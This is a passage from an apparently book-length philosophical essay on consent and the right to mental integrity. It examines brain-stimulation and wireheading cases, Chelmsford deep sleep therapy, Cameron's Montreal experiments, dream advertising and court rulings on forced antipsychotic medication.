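Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, argues in History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?* that people judge him by the standards of a later time. She is partly right. Baumeister notes that for almost twenty years nearly all public accounts praised the programme, and that sharp criticism came only in the early 1970s. Many American doctors also thought the Nuremberg Code was meant for Nazi criminals and had little to do with their own hospitals. But the Code had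 already required voluntary consent for three years when the programme began, so doctors could have followed it. The defence is also weaker for other work from the same department. According to The Independent's *The Man Who Fried Gay People's Brains*, Heath tested a drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades, which suggests he knew that people would object.

### Wanting the current and liking it

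B-19's pressing and protests don't show how much he enjoyed the current, because he, like Olds's rats, may have wanted it more than he liked it. *Can They Feel?*, an article on pain and pleasure in patients who cannot communicate, describes another part of reward besides wanting and liking. This part, called learning, consists of the associations and predictions that people form from past rewards. Heath's plan for B-19 depended on learning, because Heath hoped that B-19 would come to associate pleasure from the electrode with women.

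The split between wanting and liking surprised the scientists who found it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed the two always went together. The leading theory then held that dopamine turned rewards into felt pleasure, but his own experiments on rats changed his mind. About thirty years of animal research and about fifteen years of results in people now support the distinction.

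Two of Heath's patients fit the distinction between wanting and pleasure well. The man chasing a lost memory pressed most for something that annoyed him, and the man with narcolepsy had a practical reason to press. B-19 is harder to classify. Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach have suggested that his electrode may have made him want more stimulation, and feel aroused, without giving him much pleasure in itself. He did report pleasure, which counts against a complete split, though he was talking to the psychiatrist who controlled the button. Heath later suggested that people stimulate themselves constantly only when they are depressed, an explanation repeated in Taylor's student essay *Wireheading* (2012). If he was right, B-19 may have been pressing for relief.

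*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of craving. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station for sensation, to treat intractable pain, and she could adjust its strength with a dial. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the current at three-quarters of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though these bursts never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current, although at full strength it had several times set off a racing heartbeat. In the last two years of the account she also had anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

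Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, quote the passage at length as a warning about what better technology might do to whole societies. One woman's case is weak evidence for effects on that scale, and Taylor adds that she had a history of addiction. But it shows that a person can compulsively pursue stimulation that makes her life worse by almost any standard, including her own. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she demanded it back after a short break.

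In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict's desire for a drug from her desire about that desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug and wishes she didn't, and on his view she identifies with the wish. That is a reason to treat the woman's begging as her real decision and her demands as symptoms. But she had the device because she was in pain, so when she demanded it back she may have been asking for pain relief, which is a good reason to want it. Her family couldn't take away the compulsion without also taking away the treatment. A lower maximum on the dial might have served both of her wishes better than confiscation.

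Neither her dial-turning nor B-19's pressing counts as consent, because each action only gets the next burst of current and doesn't authorise anyone to do anything. A man who eats every biscuit on a plate hasn't agreed to have somebody refill it forever. Unlike biscuits, the current acts directly on the system that makes a person reach for more, so her failure to stop was poor evidence that she wanted to continue.

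### Asking for a happier setting

Deep brain stimulation became an established treatment for movement disorders from the 1980s onwards. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin, and a clinician sets the strength of the current from outside the body. Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved it for Parkinson's disease, and researchers have been testing it for depression, addiction and other psychiatric conditions, sometimes by stimulating parts of the reward system. Unlike Heath's early patients, today's patients or their representatives normally sign a consent form, but the current can have effects well beyond those they agreed to.

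Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described one such patient in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012). He was a German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. His doctors tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety at each. He grew happier as the voltage rose, and at the highest setting the feeling overwhelmed him. He and his doctors settled on a moderate level. Before he went home, he asked them to turn it up again, but they declined. He already felt well and wanted to be a little happier in the weeks ahead.

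Refusing this man's request is different from making somebody happy against his will. A patient's consent permits a doctor to treat him, but it doesn't oblige the doctor to give him whatever he asks for. The doctors could reasonably worry that more current would make him manic or weaken his judgment about how much he needed. He also made the request soon after feeling the effect of a stronger setting, so it might have been the start of a craving.

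Still, their refusal needs a better reason than that he was already happy enough. Doctors raise the mood of depressed people without first proving that an average mood is the right one, and Taylor argues that the level we call normal is arbitrary. A cheerful person who wants to be more cheerful isn't confused just because other people manage with less. This patient also couldn't easily take his request elsewhere, because only a specialist could change the setting. If a small increase had proved safe, and he had still wanted it after some weeks at the lower level, the case for refusing him would have been fairly weak.

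Brain stimulation sometimes has benefits that nobody intended, and Koivuniemi and Otto collect several examples. Electrodes implanted to treat a man's anxiety did not relieve it, but his alcohol dependence largely went away. Another patient received stimulation for obesity and kept gaining weight, but his verbal memory improved. A woman treated for depression kept relapsing but lost the symptoms of her anorexia. Koivuniemi and Otto argue that doctors who continue the stimulation for the sake of the new effect need fresh consent. Without it, the doctors commit what they call mind control, which requires that the stimulation changes the person's behaviour, that the person hasn't consented to the change, and that whoever controls the device intends it.

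Koivuniemi and Otto apply the test to an earlier experiment by the Spanish-born physiologist José Delgado and two colleagues. A reserved man with epilepsy became euphoric, joked and sang loudly when the experimenters stimulated part of his brain. The first time may have been an accident, but they held three such sessions, and by the last they knew what to expect. Koivuniemi and Otto count this as mind control, even though they think the experimenters acted from curiosity rather than malice. That seems right, though their definition requires a change in behaviour, so it would miss a doctor who secretly made a patient more contented if the patient never mentioned it and behaved as before. Anyone who thinks people have a right over their own minds would say the doctor wronged that patient in the same way the experimenters wronged the singing man.

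Recent writing on consent tries to address several of these problems before surgery. *From Lobotomy to Connectomics*, a 2026 review of psychosurgery, recommends that clinicians use specific tools to assess psychiatric patients' capacity to consent, since illness may have impaired it. It says the consent procedure should explain that some operations are experimental and their outcome uncertain, and should set out the realistic risks and benefits. The review singles out the danger that patients will believe a trial exists to give them personal care, particularly if they see surgery as their last chance. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2021) examined what patients with severe depression and their carers expected of the treatment, and its title shows how strong such hopes can be. Desperation doesn't make a choice invalid, but it gives doctors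 a reason to check that the patient has also taken in the risks and the uncertain outcome.

Patients also need to know that the stimulation may change their character. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Negative Dimension*, cite reports of increased impulsivity and aggression, altered sexual behaviour, and a patient with Parkinson's disease who said he no longer recognised himself. A surgeon can list these effects on a consent form, but it is much harder to explain to patients what it will be like to see their own changed behaviour as reasonable.

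Some patients can't give consent. *Treating Aggression and Self-destructive Behaviors by Stimulating the Nucleus Accumbens*, a 2021 series of six cases, includes two adults who lacked capacity and whose parents signed for them. A 16-year-old signed along with both his parents. An ethics commission approved each operation individually, and all six patients had had at least five years of failed treatment. Requiring a parent's permission is a safeguard against abuse, but the parent also has to live with the aggression, so someone should ask whether the operation would benefit the patient or only make the patient easier to manage.

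### The Dutch patient

In the cases so far, doctors could hope to find out what the patient wanted, but in a case reported in 2004 by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, the answer depended on the stimulator's setting. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. With the current on, he could move acceptably well, but he became manic, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions about his treatment. Mood-stabilising drugs didn't help. When his doctors reduced the stimulation, the mania disappeared and his capacity returned, but he was so disabled that he couldn't leave his bed. His options were to live in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move.

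His doctors put the choice to him with the stimulation reduced. He chose the current and the psychiatric ward, and they followed his decision.

They were right to ask him in that condition, because it was the only one in which he had the capacity to consent. That was the reason to prefer his clear-headed opinion. Its coming from his natural state was not a good reason, since his disease naturally left him in bed, unable to move. Nor did misery make him incapable. People make valid decisions in pain and fear every day, and a doctor who discounted the wishes of every unhappy patient could justify imposing almost anything that would cheer them up. His capacity depended on whether he could understand and weigh the two lives on offer, and he was unusually well informed because he had lived both.

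His choice was a form of advance consent, in which he agreed while capable to something that would continue when he was not. People often do this for short periods, as when they accept a general anaesthetic. Some also make what lawyers and doctors call a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, when well, that her doctors should treat her during her next episode even if she refuses. The Dutch patient, by contrast, asked his doctors to keep him in a state of mania, which a clear-headed person may find harder to accept.

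In *On Liberty*, Mill denied that a person can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. One could object to the Dutch patient's consent on similar grounds, since he also gave up the power to run his own life. But a doctor can turn a stimulator down. If the team lowers the current at agreed times, waits until his capacity to decide returns and asks him again, he keeps a real chance to change his mind. Each break puts him back in bed, so he might reasonably ask for fewer of them. Without any breaks, his consent would become very like the sale Mill ruled out, because only the doctors could end the stimulation.

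A harder problem arises if, after a month on the ward, he is manic and demands that the staff switch the device off. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes a person expressed while competent should govern what happens to her after she loses capacity, because they express her view of what her whole life should be like. He thought doctors should respect a woman's earlier refusal of treatment even if she now has dementia and is enjoying her days. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this sacrifices the patient's current interests to values she may no longer hold or understand. She also pointed out that people often sign such instructions with little idea of what their later lives will be like.

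The last point hardly applies to a man who had already been manic and had seen the debts it left him with. But Dresser's main argument does apply, because if the mania became terrifying, his earlier consent would be a poor reason to leave him in it. The staff could lower the current and ask him, without having to decide which of his two selves was the authentic one. Because they can do this, a manic patient's objection should count as a strong reason to reopen the question, even though it can't settle it.

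The usual philosophical test doesn't support resolving the conflict by treating the manic man as a different person who isn't bound by anyone's earlier wishes. On Parfit's account, as Ligthart and colleagues explain it, somebody remains the same person if enough memories, beliefs, intentions and other features carry over from each day to the next, where "enough" means at least half the number that carry over in nearly every actual person's life. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh considers it implausible that deep brain stimulation would normally break so many connections. The Dutch patient was almost certainly the same person throughout, which is why he could decide for his own future and why his later suffering would matter to his earlier self.

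A year after surgery, stronger stimulation brought out a childlike personality in a patient with Tourette's syndrome. When the doctors lowered the current, he returned to normal and remembered nothing of the episode. He might still be the same person by Parfit's test, but he couldn't consent to that state in advance with the kind of knowledge the Dutch patient had, because he knew about it only from what others told him.

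Advance consent is a weaker justification when the person still has capacity after the change. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit great estates and signs a document giving them to the peasants. He tells his wife that only she can revoke it and asks her never to do so, even if he later changes his mind. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. We can sympathise with her loyalty to the young man, but if he had instead instructed a surgeon to operate on him later, the older man could have refused, because a patient with capacity may withdraw consent. Wireheading could make this right useless without removing it, because a man whose device keeps him perfectly content may never feel any reason to withdraw consent. Taylor proposes that anyone who wants stronger stimulation should first have to spend time without the device. The same rule could apply to continuing with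 the device, but the break would have to last until any withdrawal symptoms had passed, since they might otherwise influence his answer more than reflection did.

### Approval after the change

Suppose the Dutch doctors had turned up the current without asking anyone, and a week later the patient, manic and delighted, had told them it was the best thing anyone had ever done for him. They could learn very little from his thanks, because he would lack capacity and the current would have produced his mood.

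If they then turned the current down and he thanked them with a clear head, that would be much better evidence. It would show that he preferred the stimulated life when he was free of its influence, so the doctors had probably guessed right about what was good for him. In the 1970s the American psychiatrist Alan Stone suggested justifying some involuntary treatment by asking whether patients would be grateful once they had recovered, a proposal that became known as the "thank you" theory. It fits best where treatment restores a person's judgment and he looks back on his illness, and poorly where the intervention itself causes the gratitude. In a 1977 article on paternalism, the philosopher Rosemary Carter refused to count later consent that the intervention had produced by distorting the person's values.

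Even if the patient is clear-headed when he thanks the doctors, his thanks can't give them consent for what they have already done. They turned up the current without his permission, when they could have asked for it. He can authorise them to continue and give up any claim to compensation. He can also forgive them, as a householder can forgive a neighbour who broke in to borrow a ladder. But if forgiveness made the original act permissible, whether the neighbour had trespassed would depend on how the householder felt days later.

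Before a procedure, a doctor can only predict whether the patient will approve of it afterward, and relying on that prediction is dangerous when the procedure itself would cause the approval. If later approval were enough to justify implanting an electrode, one that made every patient grateful for it would be justified even in those who had refused it in writing. The doctor has to consider what the patient would think of the change before it altered his judgment, and if he is awake and capable of deciding, the doctor can find out by asking him.

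The Dutch patient's doctors could at least check their answer afterwards by lowering the current, letting the mania fade and asking him again. A surgeon who permanently altered the same tissue could afterwards ask only the patient as the operation had changed him.

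## Sleep imposed on patients in Sydney and Montreal

Doctors at Chelmsford Private Hospital in north-western Sydney kept psychiatric patients unconscious for days or weeks. The Dutch patient's doctors could lower the current and ask him what he wanted, but nobody could ask the Chelmsford patients anything until the drugs wore off. In Montreal, Ewen Cameron also put patients into long drugged sleep and played them recorded messages. Both cases involved serious harm and a lack of consent, so neither shows on its own how much of the wrong came from each. Two milder examples help to separate them: advertising designed to enter people's dreams, and an imaginary treatment that harmlessly removes the need for sleep.

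### Deep sleep at Chelmsford

Psychiatrists in Zurich began using prolonged drugged sleep in the 1920s, and doctors gave it to many traumatised soldiers during the Second World War. It had become less popular by about 1963, when Harry Bailey introduced it at Chelmsford. According to the archival history on Research Data Australia, Bailey believed that a sufficiently sedated brain would shut down and reset itself. He used the treatment for depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, obesity and addiction.

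Bailey explained his method to a coroner in 1967, after a patient, Ronald Carter, died. Sexton's *Chelmsford and the Role of the Coroner* quotes his evidence. Repeated doses of several drugs kept patients asleep for about 23 and a half hours a day, and staff fed them through a nasal tube. While asleep, some patients also received electroconvulsive therapy, in which a current through the brain sets off a seizure.

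Carter's chart recorded 1,600 milligrams of the barbiturate Tuinal on 29 April, 2,000 on each of the next two days and 2,400 on 2 May. Carter died on 3 May. Bailey agreed that 2,000 to 4,000 milligrams taken all at once could kill someone, but insisted that these doses were safe. He had let the nurses decide how much to give and how often. A pharmacologist called the combination of drugs dangerous, and a professor of psychiatry said that nurses should not have had that discretion. But the professor declined to condemn the treatment itself, and the doctor who performed the post-mortem agreed that it was well proven. The coroner found no case against anyone, and the treatment continued for more than a decade.

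"Sleep" is a misleading word for what the patients went through. *Deep sleep therapy*, a statement by the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists (RANZCP), describes a comatose or semi-comatose state that is not normal sleep. A noise or a full bladder will wake an ordinary sleeper, but not someone who has been given enough barbiturate. The college says that survivors' injuries ranged from chronic panic to permanent amnesia, and that nobody has shown the treatment to work for any psychiatric condition.

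The Royal Commission that later investigated the hospital counted 24 deaths. NSW State Archives' *Death files* describes these as deep sleep patients who died at Chelmsford or within days of leaving it. The figure excludes later suicides, and it doesn't by itself establish that the treatment caused every death. Commission staff sent each file to experts and asked whether the death certificate was accurate and whether the treatment had contributed. AusDoc's *‘Deep sleep therapy’ GP heads back to court* gives a count of 23. In his book *Fair Game* (2016), the journalist Steve Cannane adds 24 patients who killed themselves within a year of their release, though he warns that some of these suicides may have had more to do with earlier illness than with the treatment. He puts the number of patients treated at over 1,000, which would mean that up to about one in forty died during the treatment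 or soon after it.

### What the Royal Commission found about consent

Acting Justice John Slattery heard evidence from 297 witnesses and delivered his main report in December 1990. He found that patients had not given informed consent. Hospital records revealed deception or fabrication to get voluntary patients into the programme without their knowing what it involved. Doctors had also illegally altered patient records and death certificates. According to Research Data Australia, Slattery also concluded that the doctors had been seriously negligent, and he saw signs of fraud and attempts to obstruct justice. He blamed every doctor who took part. He blamed Bailey, who had killed himself in 1985, most of all, because he thought the hospital would never have used the treatment without him.

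The word "voluntary" could easily hide this deception, because in psychiatry it means only that no legal order put the patient in hospital. A man who walked into Chelmsford hoping to lose weight had agreed to be a patient there, but not necessarily to be put in a coma.

Members of the Church of Scientology, which campaigns against psychiatry, had helped to expose the hospital. One of them, a nurse called Rosa Nicholson, secretly photocopied its records. The church had a motive to exaggerate, so there is good reason to check its claims. But Slattery's findings don't depend on trusting the church, because he had the hospital's own records and many witnesses.

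Two of the doctors contested this history in court. John Herron, a psychiatrist, and John Gill, a general practitioner who part-owned the hospital, sued Cannane and his publisher, HarperCollins, for defamation. They lost in 2020 but won on appeal. In *Herron v HarperCollins Publishers Australia Pty Ltd* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia held that the trial judge had made several errors, including relying on reports by four dead experts, whom nobody could cross-examine, and accepting that it was reasonable for Cannane not to seek the two doctors' side of the story.

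In *Herron v HarperCollins Publishers Australia Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2020 judgment. It entered judgment for Gill because the publishers had no defence to the accusation that he had defrauded his patients' health funds, and it ordered a retrial of the remaining issues. Herron's claim had ended with his death in 2021.

The retrial never happened. Lawyerly's *Deep sleep defamation case against HarperCollins finally put to rest* reported in July 2023 that the parties had reached a confidential settlement. According to AusDoc's *‘We are vindicated’*, HarperCollins apologised and admitted the book had defamed Gill, who said he and Herron had always denied wrongdoing. Cannane did not apologise and stands by his book, according to Ortega (2023), a journalist who sharply criticised the settlement.

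The conclusions in the Federal Court of Australia's *Herron v HarperCollins Publishers Australia Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2020) therefore no longer stand. The trial judge had called the treatment dangerous and experimental, and had inferred that the doctors told none of the patients about its dangers. The appeal judges decided the case on evidence and defamation law. They didn't decide that the treatment was safe or that patients had agreed to it, and they left the Royal Commission's findings unchanged.

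In an earlier case before another court, a jury awarded $60,000 to Barry Hart, an actor and gym owner who had gone to Herron with anxiety. The award was for false imprisonment, assault and battery, because Herron had given him deep sleep and electroshock without his consent. In Cannane's account, Hart refused to sign a form on arrival when he noticed that it gave permission for electroshock. When he admitted to being nervous, someone gave him a pill to calm him down. Staff then kept him unconscious for ten days and gave him electroshock six times. The file his solicitor later obtained contained no signed consent to electroshock, and somebody had cut off the bottom of the admission slip. The patients whom staff deceived never had a chance to refuse the coma, but Hart, like the woman who told her dentist that she didn't want a sedative, had refused the electroshock he was given.

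### Depatterning and psychic driving in Montreal

Cameron directed the Allan Memorial Institute, the psychiatric wing of Montreal's Royal Victoria Hospital. He published his methods in psychiatric journals, so their general outline is undisputed. In "depatterning", he tried to break down a patient's established ways of thinking and behaving with prolonged drugged sleep and far more electroshock than psychiatrists normally used. In "psychic driving", he played patients a short recorded message over and over, hoping it would help build healthier patterns.

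In a follow-up study from inside the institute, Schwartzman and Termansen reported in 1967 that about 60 per cent of the intensive electroshock patients who answered had lasting gaps in their memory. The gaps covered between six months and ten years before the treatment. From 1957, the CIA had secretly paid for part of Cameron's work through a front organisation, under MK-ULTRA, its research programme on controlling minds. In 1992 the Canadian government offered $100,000 each to former patients whom the treatment had reduced to a childlike state, but did not accept legal liability.

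Much of the news coverage comes from a lawsuit that has not yet gone to trial. The plaintiffs allege that patients heard messages between 250,000 and 500,000 times, according to CP24's *MK-ULTRA mind control class action authorized by Quebec Superior Court* (2025). The messages began with criticisms that patients had often made of themselves, such as "you are selfish", and later became positive, such as "you are lovable". The plaintiffs say that staff often subdued patients with sedatives and paralysing drugs while the tape played, and that patients had not given informed consent or even known about the experiments.

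Lana Ponting, one of the two lead plaintiffs, was 16 when a judge sent her to the institute for a month in 1958 because she kept running away from home. Her medical records indicate that she received LSD, barbiturates and nitrous oxide, according to Hürriyet's *Bu kapıdan içeri girdiğinde çocuk denecek yaştaydı*, which relays her interview with the BBC. In one note, Cameron wrote that the nitrous oxide made her tense and extremely violent, and that she threw herself off the bed and began to scream. Ponting says she did not know she was part of an experiment.

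Reports disagree about whether Cameron deprived his patients of sleep or put them to sleep. TVA Nouvelles' *On réclame justice et excuses pour les victimes* (2020) lists sleep deprivation among the treatments. So does CP24, but the same article describes two 30-day periods of drug-induced sleep for the father of Julie Tanny, the other lead plaintiff. He had gone to the institute in 1957 with facial pain. Éducaloi's public summary, *A Class Action for Victims of the MKULTRA Program*, mentions artificial comas and sensory deprivation, but not keeping patients awake. Jordan Torbay, a doctoral student who researches Cameron's experiments, also told the BBC about sleeping drugs, sensory deprivation and induced coma. Since Cameron's own papers describe prolonged sleep too, he almost certainly put patients to sleep, and some reporters may have confused sensory deprivation with sleep deprivation.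 The drugs, shocks and tapes could still have kept some patients awake at other times.

Justice Dominique Poulin of the Quebec Superior Court authorised the class action on 31 July 2025 against the hospital, McGill University and the Canadian government. Authorisation lets a case proceed towards trial but doesn't mean the judge accepts the claims. The plaintiffs had also sued the United States, but Quebec's highest court held that it was immune, as CTV News' *MK-ULTRA mind-control experiments* reported.

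The hospital then asked for permission to appeal, citing two earlier cases, Morrow and Kastner, in which Quebec courts had rejected similar claims. It argued that those judgments confirmed that Cameron's treatments were acceptable by the medical standards of the time and that it was not responsible for his actions. Justice Geneviève Marcotte of the Quebec Court of Appeal refused permission on 13 November 2025 (*Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal*, 2025). She agreed with Poulin that the new case was different because it alleges a systematic, abusive experiment that the institutions supported, not just malpractice by one doctor. The class action can therefore continue. Canadian Lawyer's *Hôpital Royal Victoria v. Tanny* notes that the court has awarded no compensation at this stage.

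The hospital also argued that the validity of each patient's consent needs individual proof. This seems right about consent, since one patient might have agreed after a proper explanation while another knew nothing. Marcotte replied that even if the class wins on the common questions, each member will have to show that the treatment made them a direct or indirect victim. The trial will also be difficult because Cameron died in 1967 and many documents no longer exist.

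### Separating the harm from the missing consent

Much of what was wrong at Chelmsford would have been wrong even if every patient had agreed. Bailey could have told a severely depressed man that he would spend two weeks in a coma, that about one patient in forty died, and that there was no good evidence that the treatment worked. If the man had understood and agreed, his consent would have been genuine, but Bailey still should not have treated him, because a doctor shouldn't offer a treatment that is both dangerous and useless.

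If Hart had woken up in perfect health, Herron would still have overridden his refusal, and the law has long treated unwanted contact as a battery even when it causes no injury. Hart's actual case was fairly close to this. According to Cannane, the trial judge thought that Hart had suffered no long-term damage and was fit for work, so he kept the question of punitive damages from the jury. That affected how much Hart could receive, but the jury still found for him.

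Even if Hart had recovered completely, his case would still be a poor example of harmless treatment without consent, because he lost ten days of his life and risked dying. An example that isolates consent has to involve a treatment that doesn't take people's time or endanger them.

### Advertising in dreams

In early 2021 the brewer Molson Coors could not advertise nationally during the Super Bowl, because a rival had exclusive rights to beer advertising. Molson Coors instead invited people to dream about its beer the night before. With advice from Deirdre Barrett, a dream researcher at Harvard, it produced a short film of mountains, waterfalls and Coors beer to watch before bed, and an eight-hour soundtrack to play overnight. The company tried this on 18 people, most of them actors, and about five reported dreams involving Coors.

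That June the sleep and dream researchers Robert Stickgold, Antonio Zadra and Adam Haar Horowitz published an open letter about the campaign, and about 40 of their colleagues signed it. They called for new rules on advertising in dreams, and were especially worried that companies would use smart speakers in bedrooms to influence people while they slept. An Israeli experiment published in 2014 makes the worry more plausible. Smokers who were exposed to the smell of cigarettes together with foul odours during one stage of sleep smoked about a third less over the following week, and they didn't remember smelling anything. Barrett was sceptical that playing advertisements to sleepers would have much effect.

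The adults who took part in the Coors campaign appear to have consented. They had to find the film, watch it and start the soundtrack, and they knew that a brewery wanted them to dream about beer. This was a silly thing to agree to, but people can consent to silly things. The objections that the campaign promotes alcohol, or teaches companies to treat sleep as another place to advertise, are reasons to regulate it, but they don't show that it wronged the people who took part.

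If a man plays the soundtrack all night, his wife may have a better complaint, because she hears it too and his agreement doesn't cover her. Suppose a hotel plays a similar recording in every room from three until four in the morning, so quietly that it wakes nobody. A few guests dream about a brand of beer, and none of them is worse off. Many people would still be angry if they found out.

A sleeping guest has less defense against a recording than a waking guest has against an advertisement. Guests see advertisements all day without agreeing to each one, and a poster in the lobby may also affect them without their noticing, but they can look away from it or remind themselves that somebody paid for it. Someone asleep can't do either, and if she forgets the recording, she can't discount its influence in the morning. The hotel has chosen the hour when its guests are least able to judge what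 they hear, without telling them. This is a clear case of manipulation by the test of whether an influence bypasses people's reasoning. The objection doesn't depend on how many beers the hotel sells as a result. Even if Barrett is right and the recording has almost no effect, the hotel has still tried to influence its guests without their knowledge.

The complaint is much less serious than Hart's. An apology, a refund and a promise to stop would probably satisfy most guests. A recovering alcoholic might have a more serious complaint, since a dream about drinking could distress him or tempt him to drink. The hotel couldn't know which guests were vulnerable in this way unless it asked, so asking is also a way of finding out whether something is harmless.

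### A harmless end to sleep

Imagine an injection that permanently removes the need for sleep without affecting health, memory or mood. People who receive it can still sleep if they like. A company doctor giving flu vaccinations to warehouse staff secretly adds the drug to one clerk's syringe. The clerk soon notices that she is never tired. If she used to sleep eight hours a night, she gains about 120 full days of waking time a year.

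It is hard to be sure that this does her no harm. If she is lonely, she may have more lonely hours to get through while her friends are asleep. Her employer may expect longer shifts, since she can no longer say she needs to go home and rest. A hedonist has to know how pleasant the extra hours will be before he can call the injection a benefit, and an objective-goods theorist will ask what she can do with them. The doctor has to talk to her to learn any of this.

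But suppose the change turns out well. She learns Italian, sees more of her sister, who works nights, and never misses sleeping. She would have agreed at once if the doctor had asked. A hedonistic utilitarian then has no remaining objection, as with the secret and faultless experience machines, but many people would still think the doctor had wronged her. She had agreed to a flu vaccination, and he used it to permanently change how she lives.

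A serious reason to distrust this reaction is that it might be a response to harm, even though the story contains none. People have learned from real life that secret injections are dangerous, and it is hard to ignore that lesson just because the drug in the story is stipulated to be safe.

We can test this by imagining a second clerk who receives the same drug at the same risk, but whose doctor explained it and asked her first. If the reaction came only from fear of the drug, the second injection should seem about as bad as the first. To most people it probably wouldn't. The sceptic can reply that asking makes the injection safer, because the clerk might mention an allergy or a plan that the change would spoil. But we can suppose that both women have the same health and plans, and that the second had nothing relevant to mention. If the first doctor still seems to have done something worse,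 then asking appears to matter in itself. This argument rests on intuition, so a determined utilitarian can reject it.

### Whether a sleeper's earlier agreement is enough

A sleeping person can consent only beforehand, as a patient does before a general anaesthetic. That is often enough, but the consent covers only what the person understood it to cover. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of Anna Mohr, who had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under the anaesthetic, her surgeon decided that her left ear needed surgery more and operated on that one instead. The court held that even a skilful operation could be a battery if she had not consented to it. By the same reasoning, a Chelmsford patient who agreed to a few days' sedation had not agreed to electroshock, and a hotel guest who agrees to "relaxing night-time audio" has not agreed to beer advertisements.

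An earlier agreement is also safer when the person will soon be able to reconsider. Someone who plays the Coors soundtrack can decide the next morning never to do it again, provided she knows what she heard. Bailey's patients were out of deep sleep for perhaps half an hour a day, and even then they had large amounts of barbiturate in their bodies. Even a patient who had properly agreed to two weeks of treatment would have had little chance to change his mind on the third day. To keep that choice open, a doctor would have had to let the drugs wear off and ask again.

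Protests from a drugged patient raise the same problem as a manic patient's demand to switch off his stimulator. If Ponting had been an adult who agreed to nitrous oxide in advance, the gas might have caused her screaming, but there would have been little harm in stopping to ask her once her head was clear.

The injection that ends the need for sleep allows no such pause if its effects are permanent. The second clerk couldn't undo her decision if she regretted it, so her doctor should make sure she has thought about the long nights as well as the extra time. He might suggest a temporary version first. After a month without needing sleep, she would know much more about what she was agreeing to and could still refuse the permanent injection.

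## Medication without agreement and the right to mental integrity

The warehouse clerk's doctor could have asked her before he changed her need for sleep. Psychiatrists and nurses sometimes treat people who have said no, and others whose illness leaves them unable to decide. In both situations, the law often lets staff give drugs that change how a patient thinks and feels. Anyone who believes people have a right over their own minds needs to explain which of these exceptions are justified. American courts have made some of the clearest attempts to limit these exceptions.

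### Forced antipsychotics

Antipsychotic drugs reduce delusions and hallucinations, mainly by blocking dopamine. They can also make people restless, sluggish or emotionally flat, and years of use can cause involuntary movements of the face and limbs that may continue after treatment stops. A patient may therefore have sensible reasons for refusing them, even if he also has strange ones.

Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, took antipsychotics willingly and then refused them. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court accepted that he had a significant liberty interest in avoiding the drugs but upheld the prison policy that allowed staff to force them on him. The Court held that a state may medicate a prisoner against his will if he has a serious mental illness, is dangerous to himself or others, and the treatment is in his medical interest. A psychiatrist, a psychologist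 and a prison official, none of them currently treating him, made the decision. Harper could attend the hearing, question witnesses and appeal, but no judge had to approve the treatment beforehand.

Harper argued that the state should first have to show that he couldn't decide for himself, and that a court should then ask what he would have chosen if he could. The majority rejected this because it left out the state's interest in reducing the danger he posed. The state can therefore force medication on a prisoner even if he fully understands the drug and its risks.

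Forced medication is easier to defend when a prisoner attacks other people than when he endangers only himself, since even Mill allowed compulsion to prevent harm to others. But danger alone doesn't explain why the state should alter his mind when guards could move him to a cell of his own. In Washington v. Harper, the prisoner suggested seclusion or physical restraint instead, and the Court replied that nobody had shown they would work as well without much burden on the prison. Some prisoners would find months of isolation worse than the drug, which is a reason to let the prisoner choose between them.

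What the Harper test permits depends on what counts as a prisoner's medical interest. A drug that made violent prisoners blissfully content, with no side effects, would remove the danger at least as well as an antipsychotic does. If doctors could count contentment itself as a medical benefit, the test would allow a prison to wirehead violent inmates who were mentally ill. The test prevents this only if treatment has to relieve the illness.

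Charles Sell's case raised a different reason for forcing drugs on someone. Sell was a dentist from Missouri who had once told doctors that communists had contaminated the gold he used for fillings. He faced charges of fraud and later of attempted murder, a court found him unfit to stand trial, and the government wanted to medicate him so that it could try him. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003), decided by six votes to three, allows this only under four conditions:

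- The government has an important interest at stake, such as trying somebody for a serious crime. The interest is weaker if the defendant has already spent a long time in custody or is likely to remain in hospital for years anyway.
- The drugs are substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would make the trial unfair.
- No less intrusive treatment is likely to achieve the same result.
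- The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

Side effects matter here because a drowsy defendant can't help his lawyer, and a jury may mistake a blank expression caused by drugs for lack of remorse. The U.S. Supreme Court also allowed Sell to appeal before his trial, since an acquittal could not undo the forced medication. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that cases meeting the standard "may be rare". But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To stand trial, defendants can be medicated by force*, the Court declined to recognise a fundamental right to refuse medication.

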